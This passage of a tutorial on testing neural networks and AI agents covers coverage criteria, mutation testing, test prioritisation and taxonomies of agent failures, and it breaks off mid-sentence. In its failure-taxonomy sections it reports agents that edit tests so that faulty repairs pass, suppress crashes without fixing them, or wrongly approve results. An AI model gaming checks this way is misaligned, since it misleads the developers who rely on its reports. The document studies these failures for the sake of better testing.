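No team can test every input under every condition, so each team has to decide when to stop. Software engineers base part of that decision on a coverage criterion, which measures how much of a system or its input space the tests have exercised. A low score means the tests have missed something. Showing that a high score means the system works is harder, and for neural networks, a high score on the best-known criterion gives little reason to think it does.

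### Code coverage

Suppose an online shop's program charges for delivery unless an order exceeds £50. If every test order is for £20, the lines that handle free delivery never run, so the tests cannot reveal a bug in them. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur during the tests. Full coverage doesn't prove the program correct. Orders for £20 and £80 cover both outcomes of the delivery decision, but only an order for exactly £50 shows whether the programmer confused "more than" with "at least".

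A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each use weights to combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on the result. The code does the same multiplications and additions for a photograph of a bear as for one of a dog. The two labels differ because of the weights and the pixels, which line coverage doesn't measure. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that ten random inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks they tested, and that a single input was enough for most of them.

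Code coverage is still useful for the conventional software around a model, such as the data pipeline or the code that handles an agent's failed tool calls.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input. With *N* for the set of neurons and *T* for the set of tests, neuron coverage is

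NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|.

The formula for neuron coverage printed in *DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered only if every test input activates it, but the accompanying text makes clear that one input is enough. Implementing the formula as printed would produce a measure that falls as the tests become more varied.

Here are the outputs of a toy network with five neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1.

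| Neuron | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the first two photos activate every neuron except D, so coverage is 80%. The third photo raises it to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the three photos activate only A, C and D, so coverage is 60%. With a threshold of 0.75, they activate only A, and coverage falls to 20%. The same tests can therefore look complete or badly inadequate depending on the threshold, and no theory determines which threshold is right.

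### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore searches for inputs that make networks disagree, and also tries to activate neurons that earlier inputs did not. It needs at least two networks that do the same job, such as three classifiers of handwritten digits.

1. The program takes an unlabelled input, called the seed, to which all the networks give the same label *c*.
2. It picks one network at random, and one neuron that no test has activated yet.
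3. It calculates how each pixel should change to lower the chosen network's confidence in *c*, keep the other networks' confidence high and raise the output of the inactive neuron.
4. It changes the image slightly in that direction, within limits that keep it realistic. One limit allows only brightening or darkening of the whole picture.
5. It repeats the calculation and the change until the chosen network disagrees with the others, and then saves the image as a test.

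Steps 3 to 5 maximise the quantity

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] is the chosen network's confidence in label *c*, the sum is over the other networks, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of the inactive neuron. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the aims. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, which, as usual, misses mistakes that all the networks share.

Pei and colleagues ran the program on networks that recognise digits or objects, steer cars, or detect malicious files. Starting from 2,000 seeds, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. In one disagreement, a steering network correctly turned left on the original picture, but turned right, towards a guardrail, when the program darkened the picture.

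These results show that searching for disagreements works, but measuring how much the neuron-coverage term contributed requires a comparison with λ₂ set to zero. Pei and colleagues made that comparison in three runs on handwritten digits. With the coverage term, the generated images were on average 7 to 30% further from their seeds, but the program found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. The researchers consider this worthwhile because the tests are more diverse and repeat the same underlying problem less often. However, they measure diversity as distance from the seed in pixel values, and a large change to an image may expose the same fault as a small one.

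### The argument from coverage to defects

The case for neuron coverage borrows its reasoning from code coverage. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as a variant of statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- An activated neuron stands for a piece of the network's logic that the tests have exercised.
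- Defects hide in logic that the tests have not exercised.
- Therefore, tests with higher neuron coverage reveal more defects.

### Neurons and logic

Activation carries some information about what a network is responding to. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images, where each image activated about 84 of a network's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46.

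Neuron coverage records which neurons a test set activates, but a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons and on how strongly each one responds. Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and mistakes a clown for a car, because a red nose activates the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. An ordinary face would activate "nose" and a red car would activate "red", so those two pictures would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

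Researchers have proposed many refinements of neuron coverage. Some count combinations of neurons, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs, and each pair has four on-off states. Neural Coverage (NLC) drops the activation threshold and measures how much the neurons' outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs, the average squared distance from their mean.

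Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion because it lacks monotonicity, the property that adding a test never lowers coverage. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

The inventors of NLC suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the tester ignores the other two and gets 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, reordering the same tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help a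 program search for new tests, because the search needs only a score to guide it, not a maximum.

### Where the errors are

A neural network can give a wrong answer using only neurons that earlier tests have activated. The claim that defects hide in unexercised logic is therefore less plausible for networks than for ordinary programs, where a bug in a line of code stays hidden until that line runs. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that wrong behaviour still appeared after coverage was complete. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause a wrong answer, spread throughout the regions that finer coverage criteria define.

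Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested the claim on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They began with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. Small edits such as misspellings changed the model's answer in the adversarial set, while similar edits left it unchanged in the noisy set. If errors came from unexercised logic, the adversarial texts should have added much more coverage than the noisy ones.

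Noisy and adversarial texts raised the test-adequacy measures by almost the same amount. One criterion counts neurons whose output exceeds the highest value seen during training. On decoder models, the design used in chatbots, noisy texts raised this measure by 21.8 percentage points and adversarial texts by 22.6. Averaged over all models and criteria, the extra gain from adversarial texts is given as 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section, while the entries in the results table average about 0.23 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but all three averages are too small to help a tester recognise an error.

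BERT is an even clearer counterexample. At a threshold of 0.25, the texts it classified correctly activated essentially all its neurons. A tester who stopped there would have had full neuron coverage and found no failures, yet the researchers could still produce thousands of misclassified texts with small edits.

### Coverage and errors found

Tests with higher coverage might still find more errors for some other reason. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for generating adversarial images and added a term that pushes inactive neurons to activate. By varying the term's strength and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, then checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better in three ways.

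| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first column includes only strong positive correlations, while the second includes any negative correlation. For the share of images that fooled the network, the other 29 results fall in between. Even so, a useful measure of adequacy should have produced far more than two strong positive correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They also point to similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

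*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared searches guided by coverage with searches guided by the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. The gradient searches found more defects. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this result with a larger model and sharper images. The result suggests that much of DeepXplore's success came from its use of gradients.

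The most favourable evidence comes from Ren and colleagues. They generated 10,000 altered texts by making random edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. In further runs, they kept a text for more editing if it raised coverage.

| Guide for the search | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random edits) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons outside their training range, in either direction | 1,815 |
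| Neurons above their training range | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The combined guide raised the share from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which matches the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match any of these results. Neuron coverage alone raised the share by 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how long the random search took, so it's unclear whether using the extra computing time for more random edits would work better.

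All these experiments define a defect as a successful attack or something close to it. A coverage criterion that doesn't help find adversarial inputs might still help find ordinary mistakes, such as misclassifying a dog in snow because the training data had no such images. None of these studies shows that it does, and anyone who presents a coverage figure as evidence of safety bears the burden of proof.

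### Coverage as a measure of diversity

A more modest defence of coverage is that it measures how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues compared their 5,000 original texts with two sets made by lightly editing a small sample of them, one the same size as the original set and one larger. A good measure should rank the originals highest, the larger edited set next and the smaller one last. The coverage criteria produced this order in 44 of 55 comparisons. (The paper reports 56 comparisons, but its tables contain 55.) The criteria also scored sets drawn from two categories above sets drawn from one, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases. Most of the failures involved NLC or thresholds so low that every set scored near 100%.

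Kim and colleagues object to this type of evaluation because a more diverse test set doesn't necessarily cover more of a network. Their objection is fair if the goal is to validate a coverage criterion. But the results are encouraging for a tester who only wants to know whether inputs are repetitive. A sharp drop in coverage between two test sets of equal size is a reason to look for duplicates or missing categories.

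A team can check the variety of its test inputs more easily without neuron coverage. If the inputs have labels, the team can count how many belong to each category. It can also remove near-copies by comparing the texts or images themselves. Neuron coverage requires access to the network's internal values, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

### Covering combinations of conditions

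Combinatorial coverage measures which combinations of conditions the team has tested the model under, and doesn't depend on the model's internals. The team lists the factors that matter, such as weather, lighting and camera angle, and a few values for each. Pairwise coverage is complete when, for any two factors, every combination of their values has appeared in at least one test. Three-way coverage requires the same for any three factors.

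Ten factors with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations. The factors form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, which makes 405 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these, which is how the following 15 tests can cover all 405. Each digit is the value (0, 1 or 2) of one factor.

| Tests 1–5 | Tests 6–10 | Tests 11–15 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 000 000 0 | 201 201 201 1 | 111 222 000 0 |
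| 111 111 111 0 | 021 021 021 2 | 222 000 111 0 |
| 222 222 222 0 | 102 102 102 2 | 000 222 111 0 |
| 012 012 012 1 | 210 210 210 2 | 111 000 222 0 |
| 120 120 120 1 | 000 111 222 0 | 222 111 000 0 |

Tests 1 to 9 cover most pairs, but in each of them factors 1, 4 and 7 have the same value, as do factors 2, 5 and 8, and factors 3, 6 and 9. Tests 10 to 15 add the combinations in which these factors differ. Any two columns then contain all nine combinations.

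These tests would include rain at night, the combination on which the hypothetical sign-reading model had a 20% error rate. They might miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a dirty lens are combined. Three-way coverage would include that combination, but it requires at least 27 tests because any three factors have 27 combinations.

For ordinary software, one run per combination is often enough, because a fault triggered by two values will appear every time they occur together. A model that is wrong on 20% of signs on wet nights would pass a single test four times out of five. The team therefore has to collect a batch of images for each row's set of conditions. At 100 images per row, the plan needs 1,500 images, which is still manageable, and the team learns an error rate for each row. If one row does badly, the team needs further tests to find out which of its 45 pairs is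 responsible, as in any designed experiment that leaves out most combinations.

Pairwise coverage includes only the factors that someone has listed, so if the list omits "background", nobody will test for snow behind a dog. Kim and colleagues describe a variant that trains a separate network to compress each input into a few numbers, then measures coverage of the combinations of those numbers. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults. The team doesn't have to list factors, but a gap in coverage may not correspond to anything a person can name or photograph.

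### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures tests by what they detect. Testers make many copies of a program, plant one small fault in each copy, such as "at least" in place of "more than", and run the tests on all of them. The mutation score is

faults detected / faults planted.

If the tests for the online shop include no order for exactly £50, the copy with "at least" passes them all, and the testers know to add that case.

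For a learned component, the tester can plant the fault in the training process. DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella published in 2021, does this with 24 types of fault derived from studies of real mistakes in machine-learning projects, such as wrong labels, missing training data and an unsuitable learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step). Suppose a team deletes all the night-time photographs from the training data and retrains its classifier. If the test set has no night-time photographs either, the accuracy may hardly change, and the undetected fault shows that the tests don't cover night-time conditions.

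Randomness in training makes it hard to tell whether a planted fault changed a model's score. If the original model scores 97.1% and the copy with the fault scores 96.8%, the gap may come from the random start alone. DeepCrime therefore trains both versions repeatedly and counts the fault as detected only if the difference between the two groups of scores is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

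The method takes a lot of compute because it trains models repeatedly. Training twenty copies of the original and twenty for each of 24 faults requires 500 runs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Changing a trained model's weights directly uses far less compute, but a random change may not resemble any mistake a developer would make.

Teams that build agents can plant faults outside the model instead. They can put a superseded procedure back into the search index, remove a safety instruction from the prompt or give a tool too many permissions, then check whether their tests detect the fault. None of these requires retraining, but the team still has to run the tests several times with and without the fault. The score also covers only the types of fault that someone thought to plant.

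### Choosing which inputs to label

A team often has more test inputs than it can afford to label. Suppose it has 100,000 photographs from its cameras and money to label 1,000. Test selection ranks the inputs so the team can label the ones most likely to reveal an error.

One approach uses the model's own uncertainty. A classifier usually gives a probability *p*ᵢ for each label. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, scores an input by

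1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

A photograph with probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% scores about 0.10, while one with 40%, 35% and 25% scores about 0.66, so the team should label the higher-scoring photograph first.

Another approach, surprise adequacy, measures how different an input is from the training data by comparing the neuron outputs they produce. One version finds the nearest training example with the label the model predicted, then divides the input's distance from that example by the example's distance from the nearest one with a different label. If these distances are 6 and 3, the surprise is 2, which means the input is far from familiar examples relative to the gap between the two labels. Testers can also use surprise as a coverage criterion by dividing its range into intervals and counting how many contain at least one test.

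The simpler approach has done better in comparisons. Feng and colleagues found that DeepGini ranked misclassified inputs higher than neuron coverage did. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, used 32,200 trained models and eight test sets, and confirmed that DeepGini beat both neuron coverage and surprise coverage. An even simpler score, the probability of the model's top label, worked equally well.

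Ranking inputs by the model's uncertainty can miss errors the model makes confidently. A classifier that relies on snow to recognise bears may give a dog in snow a 99% probability of being a bear, which puts the photograph near the bottom of the ranking. Ranking by distance from the training data could move it up, but only if the network's neurons respond to something besides the snow. It is therefore sensible to spend part of the labelling budget on inputs chosen at random.

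The random inputs also let the team estimate how often the system will fail in use, provided they reflect what users will send. If 300 of the 1,000 most uncertain photographs are misclassified, that doesn't mean the model's error rate is 30%, because the team deliberately picked hard cases.

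## Failure categories: grouping the failures that testing finds

A team that has found 300 misclassified photographs can't investigate every one, but it probably doesn't need to, because many will have the same cause. Sorting the failures into groups lets the team see which problems are common, assign each problem to someone who can fix it, and check later whether that group has shrunk. Unlike the failure modes on an FMEA worksheet, which the team has to imagine, these groups come from failures that have already happened.

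### Symptom, input and cause

A team can group the same failures by what went wrong, by the kind of input, or by the cause. Here are four failures of an imaginary customer-service agent.

| Failure | Symptom | Kind of input | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No refund | Order over 90 days old | Search tool returns only recent orders |
| B | Agent denies that the order exists | Order over 90 days old | Search tool returns only recent orders |
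| C | No refund | Order paid with a voucher | Agent has no permission to refund vouchers |
| D | No refund | Order over 90 days old | Prompt states an outdated refund deadline |

Grouping by symptom puts A, C and D together, although they need three different repairs. Grouping by input puts A, B and D together, although repairing the search tool would not fix D. Only grouping by cause shows that a single repair would fix both A and B.

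Symptoms are visible as soon as a test fails, and the owner can use them to see how failures affect users. Testers can use the kind of input to decide what to collect more of. Developers can use the cause to decide what to change, but somebody has to diagnose it first, so a cause label written on first reading is often a guess.

Humbatova and colleagues published a taxonomy of causes in 2020. They read 1,059 items about deep-learning software from GitHub and Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who described faults that the written sources had not revealed. The taxonomy has five main groups: the model's structure, its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. Each group covers something a developer can change. A taxonomy of symptoms would instead have groups such as "crash" and "low accuracy". The low-accuracy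 group would combine causes that Humbatova and colleagues separate, such as wrong labels, a badly chosen learning rate and a network with too few layers.

In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 13 of the 15 fault categories had each been experienced by at least half of the respondents. The taxonomy predates agents built on language models, so it is little help to a team whose problem is a prompt or a tool permission. It could also draw on repaired bugs, which usually come with a record of what the developer changed. Such records are hard to get for agents, because a failed run leaves only a trace of what happened. Researchers who study agents therefore tend to start from symptoms.

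### Reading failures and naming them

Testers can group failures by open coding, a method social scientists often use to build categories. The testers read the failures and name what they find, without a list prepared in advance.

1. Draw a random sample of failures.
2. Have at least two people read each one and write free notes on what went wrong.
3. Merge notes that describe the same thing into named categories, called codes.
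4. Write a codebook that gives each code a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases.
5. Have several people label a new batch independently, using the codebook.
6. Compare the labels, discuss the disagreements and revise the definitions. Repeat until people agree and new batches stop producing new codes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed much the same procedure in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, which examined three programming tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The researchers sampled 150 of the 329 bugs on which at least one tool had failed. Two doctoral students first read 50 traces from one tool independently and agreed on nine preliminary categories. Four annotators then worked through the sample, two to a case, and marked the categories that applied, the step at which the decisive mistake occurred, and its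 causes and effects. Any annotator could propose a new category, but none proved necessary.

The result was 342 failures sorted into 25 detailed categories. One is "evasive repair", in which the tool adds code that suppresses a crash without fixing the underlying fault. Another is "validation retreat", in which the tool edits the test so that its faulty repair passes. A developer can learn far more from these names than from "issue not solved". However, some of the cases may not have been failures, because OpenAI later found flawed tests in the benchmark.

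The main round of labelling took about 620 person-hours, or four hours per bug. How many cases a team has to read depends on how rare a category it wants to find. If a category makes up a share *p* of all failures, a random sample of *n* failures contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A category that makes up 1% of failures has about a 40% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 failures and a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the same effect on 3,211 failed debates, in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Samples of 50 debates contained every broad category but only 81% of the 26 most detailed ones, while samples of 500 contained 95% of them. A small sample is enough to learn the main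 types of failure, but it can easily miss a rare and dangerous one.

### Agreement between annotators

Counts of failures mean little if another annotator would have sorted the cases differently. Suppose two people each label the same 100 failures.

| | Second person: wrong tool | Second person: ignored result | Second person: stopped early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First person: wrong tool** | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
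| **First person: ignored result** | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| **First person: stopped early** | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 20 + 14 = 74 failures. Both use the labels for 50%, 30% and 20% of the cases, so by chance they would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. Cohen's kappa, the same measure that testers use to check a model judge, is

κ = (0.74 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.58.

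The table is more useful than the kappa for improving the codebook. Of the 26 disagreements, 14 are between "wrong tool" and "ignored result", so the codebook probably needs a rule for an agent that ignores one result and then calls the wrong tool. The team could also merge the two labels. That would raise raw agreement to 88% but kappa to only about 0.63, and developers would no longer know which of the two problems they had.

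Liu and colleagues report kappas of 0.72 to 0.77 between pairs of annotators. By a common convention, anything above 0.6 is substantial agreement. But a high kappa doesn't show that the categories are correct, because two people who share a misunderstanding will also agree.

### Three sets of categories for agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents work together, such as ChatDev, where the agents play the staff of a software company. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. In each of three rounds, three annotators labelled five traces independently, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions of the failure modes. The final list has 14 modes in three groups.

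| Group | Modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 5 | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not noticing that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 6 | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 3 | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, after spending about ten hours resolving disagreements. In a further round on two systems that had not been used to develop the definitions, they reached 0.79, which is a better guide to how well the codebook works for other people's agents.

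OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. The five system-design modes accounted for about 44% of the recorded failures, and repeated steps alone for about 16%. Better design would not necessarily remove that 44%, because some modes in the category describe symptoms rather than causes. An agent might repeat steps because the system gives it no record of past ones or because its model is weak. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from the models' own limits. They tested a design change in ChatDev, where the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. This is good evidence about one repair, but the other modes need similar tests.

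*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled individual steps instead of whole runs. Its annotators marked 841 mistakes, nearly six per trace, in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or repaired software. Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions made up 353 of them, or 42%.

This figure partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. To provoke mistakes in the software tasks, they added constraints, such as limits on output length, which gave the agent more rules to break. The boundaries between categories also affect the count. In one published example, an agent printed a complete file listing despite an instruction to print no more than 500 characters. The annotators classified this as poor handling of context, but it would fit equally well under failure to follow instructions.

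The number of failures in a category is also a poor guide to priorities. Deshpande and colleagues rated about 44% of the mistakes in the output category as low-impact, while failures of outside services were rare but could ruin a whole run. They call agreement among annotators high because reviewers changed the labels on only 5 to 6% of the steps they checked. That rate isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.9, because most steps contained no mistake and reviewers were correcting existing labels rather than labeling the steps from scratch.

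Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, aim to show developers which part of an agent's environment to change, which neither of the previous studies was designed to do. They argue that a single label for a failed task is too vague for this purpose. For example, "retrieved the wrong information" could mean that the agent misread a reply, never looked for a piece of data or misunderstood the request. They therefore split each task into subtasks and label the first one that goes wrong.

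Song and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest alternative. The agent has to retrieve the customer's profile, list the reservations, find the cheapest flight and change the booking. They divide the last subtask further into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change. If the agent misjudges the rules, developers can have the booking software check them. That check would not help an agent that understands the rules but enters the wrong flight number.

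Song and colleagues derived six failure modes from 142 failed traces: failing to find all the necessary data, losing track of the current state, miscalculating from a tool's output, breaking a business rule, disobeying the user, and running out of turns or text allowance. They designed changes to the tools and environment for every mode except disobeying the user. When they tested these changes on 100 tasks left out of the analysis, average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5%, with no change to the agents or models.

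This study gives the best evidence of the three that its categories are useful, because the repairs worked on tasks that nobody had read while defining the categories. It doesn't show that other categories would have led to worse repairs. Labelling only the first failed subtask also misses any independent mistake later in the run, which developers may find only after fixing the first.

### Mistakes in successful runs

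A mistake that is common among failures may be just as common among successes. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and found at least one mistake in 91% of them.

| Category | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mistakes | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
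| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

The comparison suggests that the debates failed mainly because the models did not recover from mistakes. A team that read only the failures would find reasoning mistakes in a third of them and might try to fix those first.

However, part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A debate in which the models keep a wrong interpretation to the end will nearly always end with a wrong answer. The researchers also used different prompts for the two sets. The prompt for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the one for successful debates withheld the outcome. They therefore interpret only the large gaps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed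 runs and 14% of successful ones. This contrast also follows partly from the definition, since an agent can wrongly approve a result only if the result is wrong.

### Language models as annotators

At four hours per case, few teams can label thousands of failures by hand. Cemri and colleagues used o1 instead and report that it matched the human labels in 94% of decisions. Its recall was 77% and its precision 83%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the failure modes that people had marked, and about a sixth of the modes it reported were wrong. These three figures imply that people marked a failure mode as present in only about 16% of decisions, so an annotator that never reported one would have matched them about 84% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, up from 0.58 before the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

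Detailed labels can be unreliable when a model assigns them from a whole trace. Pitre and colleagues gave several off-the-shelf models complete debates and asked them to assign the categories directly. The models sometimes recognised broad categories but did much worse on detailed ones. Many of the detailed categories require an annotator to follow a point through several rounds and decide whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake.

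The same researchers got much better labels from a more structured process that also relied on small language models. It first reduced each debate to a short card of events with supporting evidence, then assigned labels from the card. On 200 debates that people had labelled, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) was 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. The process had also produced the categories, which may have made them easier for it to apply. Even so, the improvement suggests that a team should have a model collect evidence before it chooses a label.

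A model's labels can also change from run to run. In another part of their study, Pitre and colleagues had a model check about 300 debates twice for premature agreement, using nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81% of the debates, for a kappa of 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models, acting as judges, also disagreed on the detailed labels for the same failures under the same definitions. Those judges saw only the final answer and the correct one, so they had little evidence of what had gone wrong earlier.

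When a model sorts failures into categories, its false alarms do the most harm where real cases are rare, as with any test oracle. A person should therefore read every case that the model puts in a rare category, such as leaks of private data, and a sample of the cases it puts in other categories.

### Old categories and new models

Cemri and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that stronger ones have since replaced, but their categories still describe some newer failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. Two cases fit well. In one, the group dropped a correct minority view, and in the other, no agent checked weak evidence from an earlier stage. In the third case, the agents' estimates drifted towards a midpoint, and no single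 failure mode described this well.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applies the 14 modes to newer models, but its chart is weak evidence that the proportions have stayed the same. Its figure for ignored task instructions, 11.8%, is identical to the one Cemri and colleagues published, so it may come from their chart rather than a new count.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) derives a new set of 20 failure modes, in four groups, from more than 2,500 runs with current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Verification is again one of the groups, and the researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Other modes are new, such as an agent reporting that a document was "not provided" when another agent has it and nobody asked for it.

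The tasks changed along with the models, so the new failure modes don't show that newer models fail differently. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a goal, while Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that act for different people or organisations and cannot see each other's files. An agent that never contacts its counterpart is a problem specific to the second setup.

The software around a model can change the mix of failures even if the model stays the same. All three tools that Liu and colleagues studied used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of them, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages, and in 51% of its failed cases it had trouble finding the right code to change. The other two were agents that tested and revised their own repairs, and about half of their failed cases involved a mistake in that loop, which Agentless doesn't have. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026)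 moved a set of database tasks to software that accepts structured tool calls instead of free text. The success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the software could now read its commands. Changing the software fixed many failures that an annotator might have blamed on the model's formatting.

The broad groups seem to carry over to new models better than the detailed modes or their frequencies. None of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would run old and new models on the same tasks in the same software, and annotators would label the results without knowing which model produced them. Until then, a team can keep an "other" label in its codebook and read a small sample afresh after each major change. If more failures start to fall under "other", the codebook is out of date.

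### Finding slices automatically

A team can read through a few hundred failures. For a larger set, such as 100,000 labelled photographs, a program can search for slices (describable kinds of input) on which the model has a high error rate. This is called slice discovery, and it usually has three steps.

1. **Embed the inputs.** A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photographs get similar numbers.
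2. **Cluster them.** The program looks for groups of similar photographs that the model often gets wrong.
3. **Describe each cluster.** A person or another program works out what the photographs have in common.

For the classifier that relies on snow to recognise bears, the program might find a cluster of misclassified dogs, ideally described as "dogs in snow". The main advantage over a list of conditions is that nobody has to think of snow beforehand.

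Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, uses a network trained on images and text together. The network embeds photographs and phrases in the same space, so Domino can describe a cluster by finding a phrase whose embedding is close to it. The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they already knew which slice the model handled badly. It found the right slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but it still missed the slice in most problems. It produced the slice's exact name in 35%.

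A correct cluster helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery programs and asked them where an object-detection model performed poorly. The programs gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but participants struggled to form hypotheses from the images. For example, a set of dogs in snow may also consist mostly of large dogs photographed at dusk, and people can't tell from the images alone which property causes the errors. Looking at similar photographs that the model labelled correctly would help, because a correctly labelled large dog on grass is evidence against size as the explanation.

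Newer methods have language models propose the descriptions. LADDER (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model sentences about the inputs and asks it to hypothesize which attributes lead to wrong predictions. Pitre and colleagues used a similar approach to extend their categories of failure. They embedded and clustered short descriptions that fitted no existing category, and GPT-4.1 mini then assigned each cluster to an existing category, proposed a new one or left it unclassified. The option to leave a cluster unclassified matters because a language model can write a plausible description of almost any collection of cases, including a random one.

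### Slices that look bad by chance

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs of every kind, so it has no weak slice to find. A program examines 1,000 random slices of 50 cases each. The average slice contains five errors, but some contain more by luck. The probability of at least ten errors, which is an error rate of 20% or more, is

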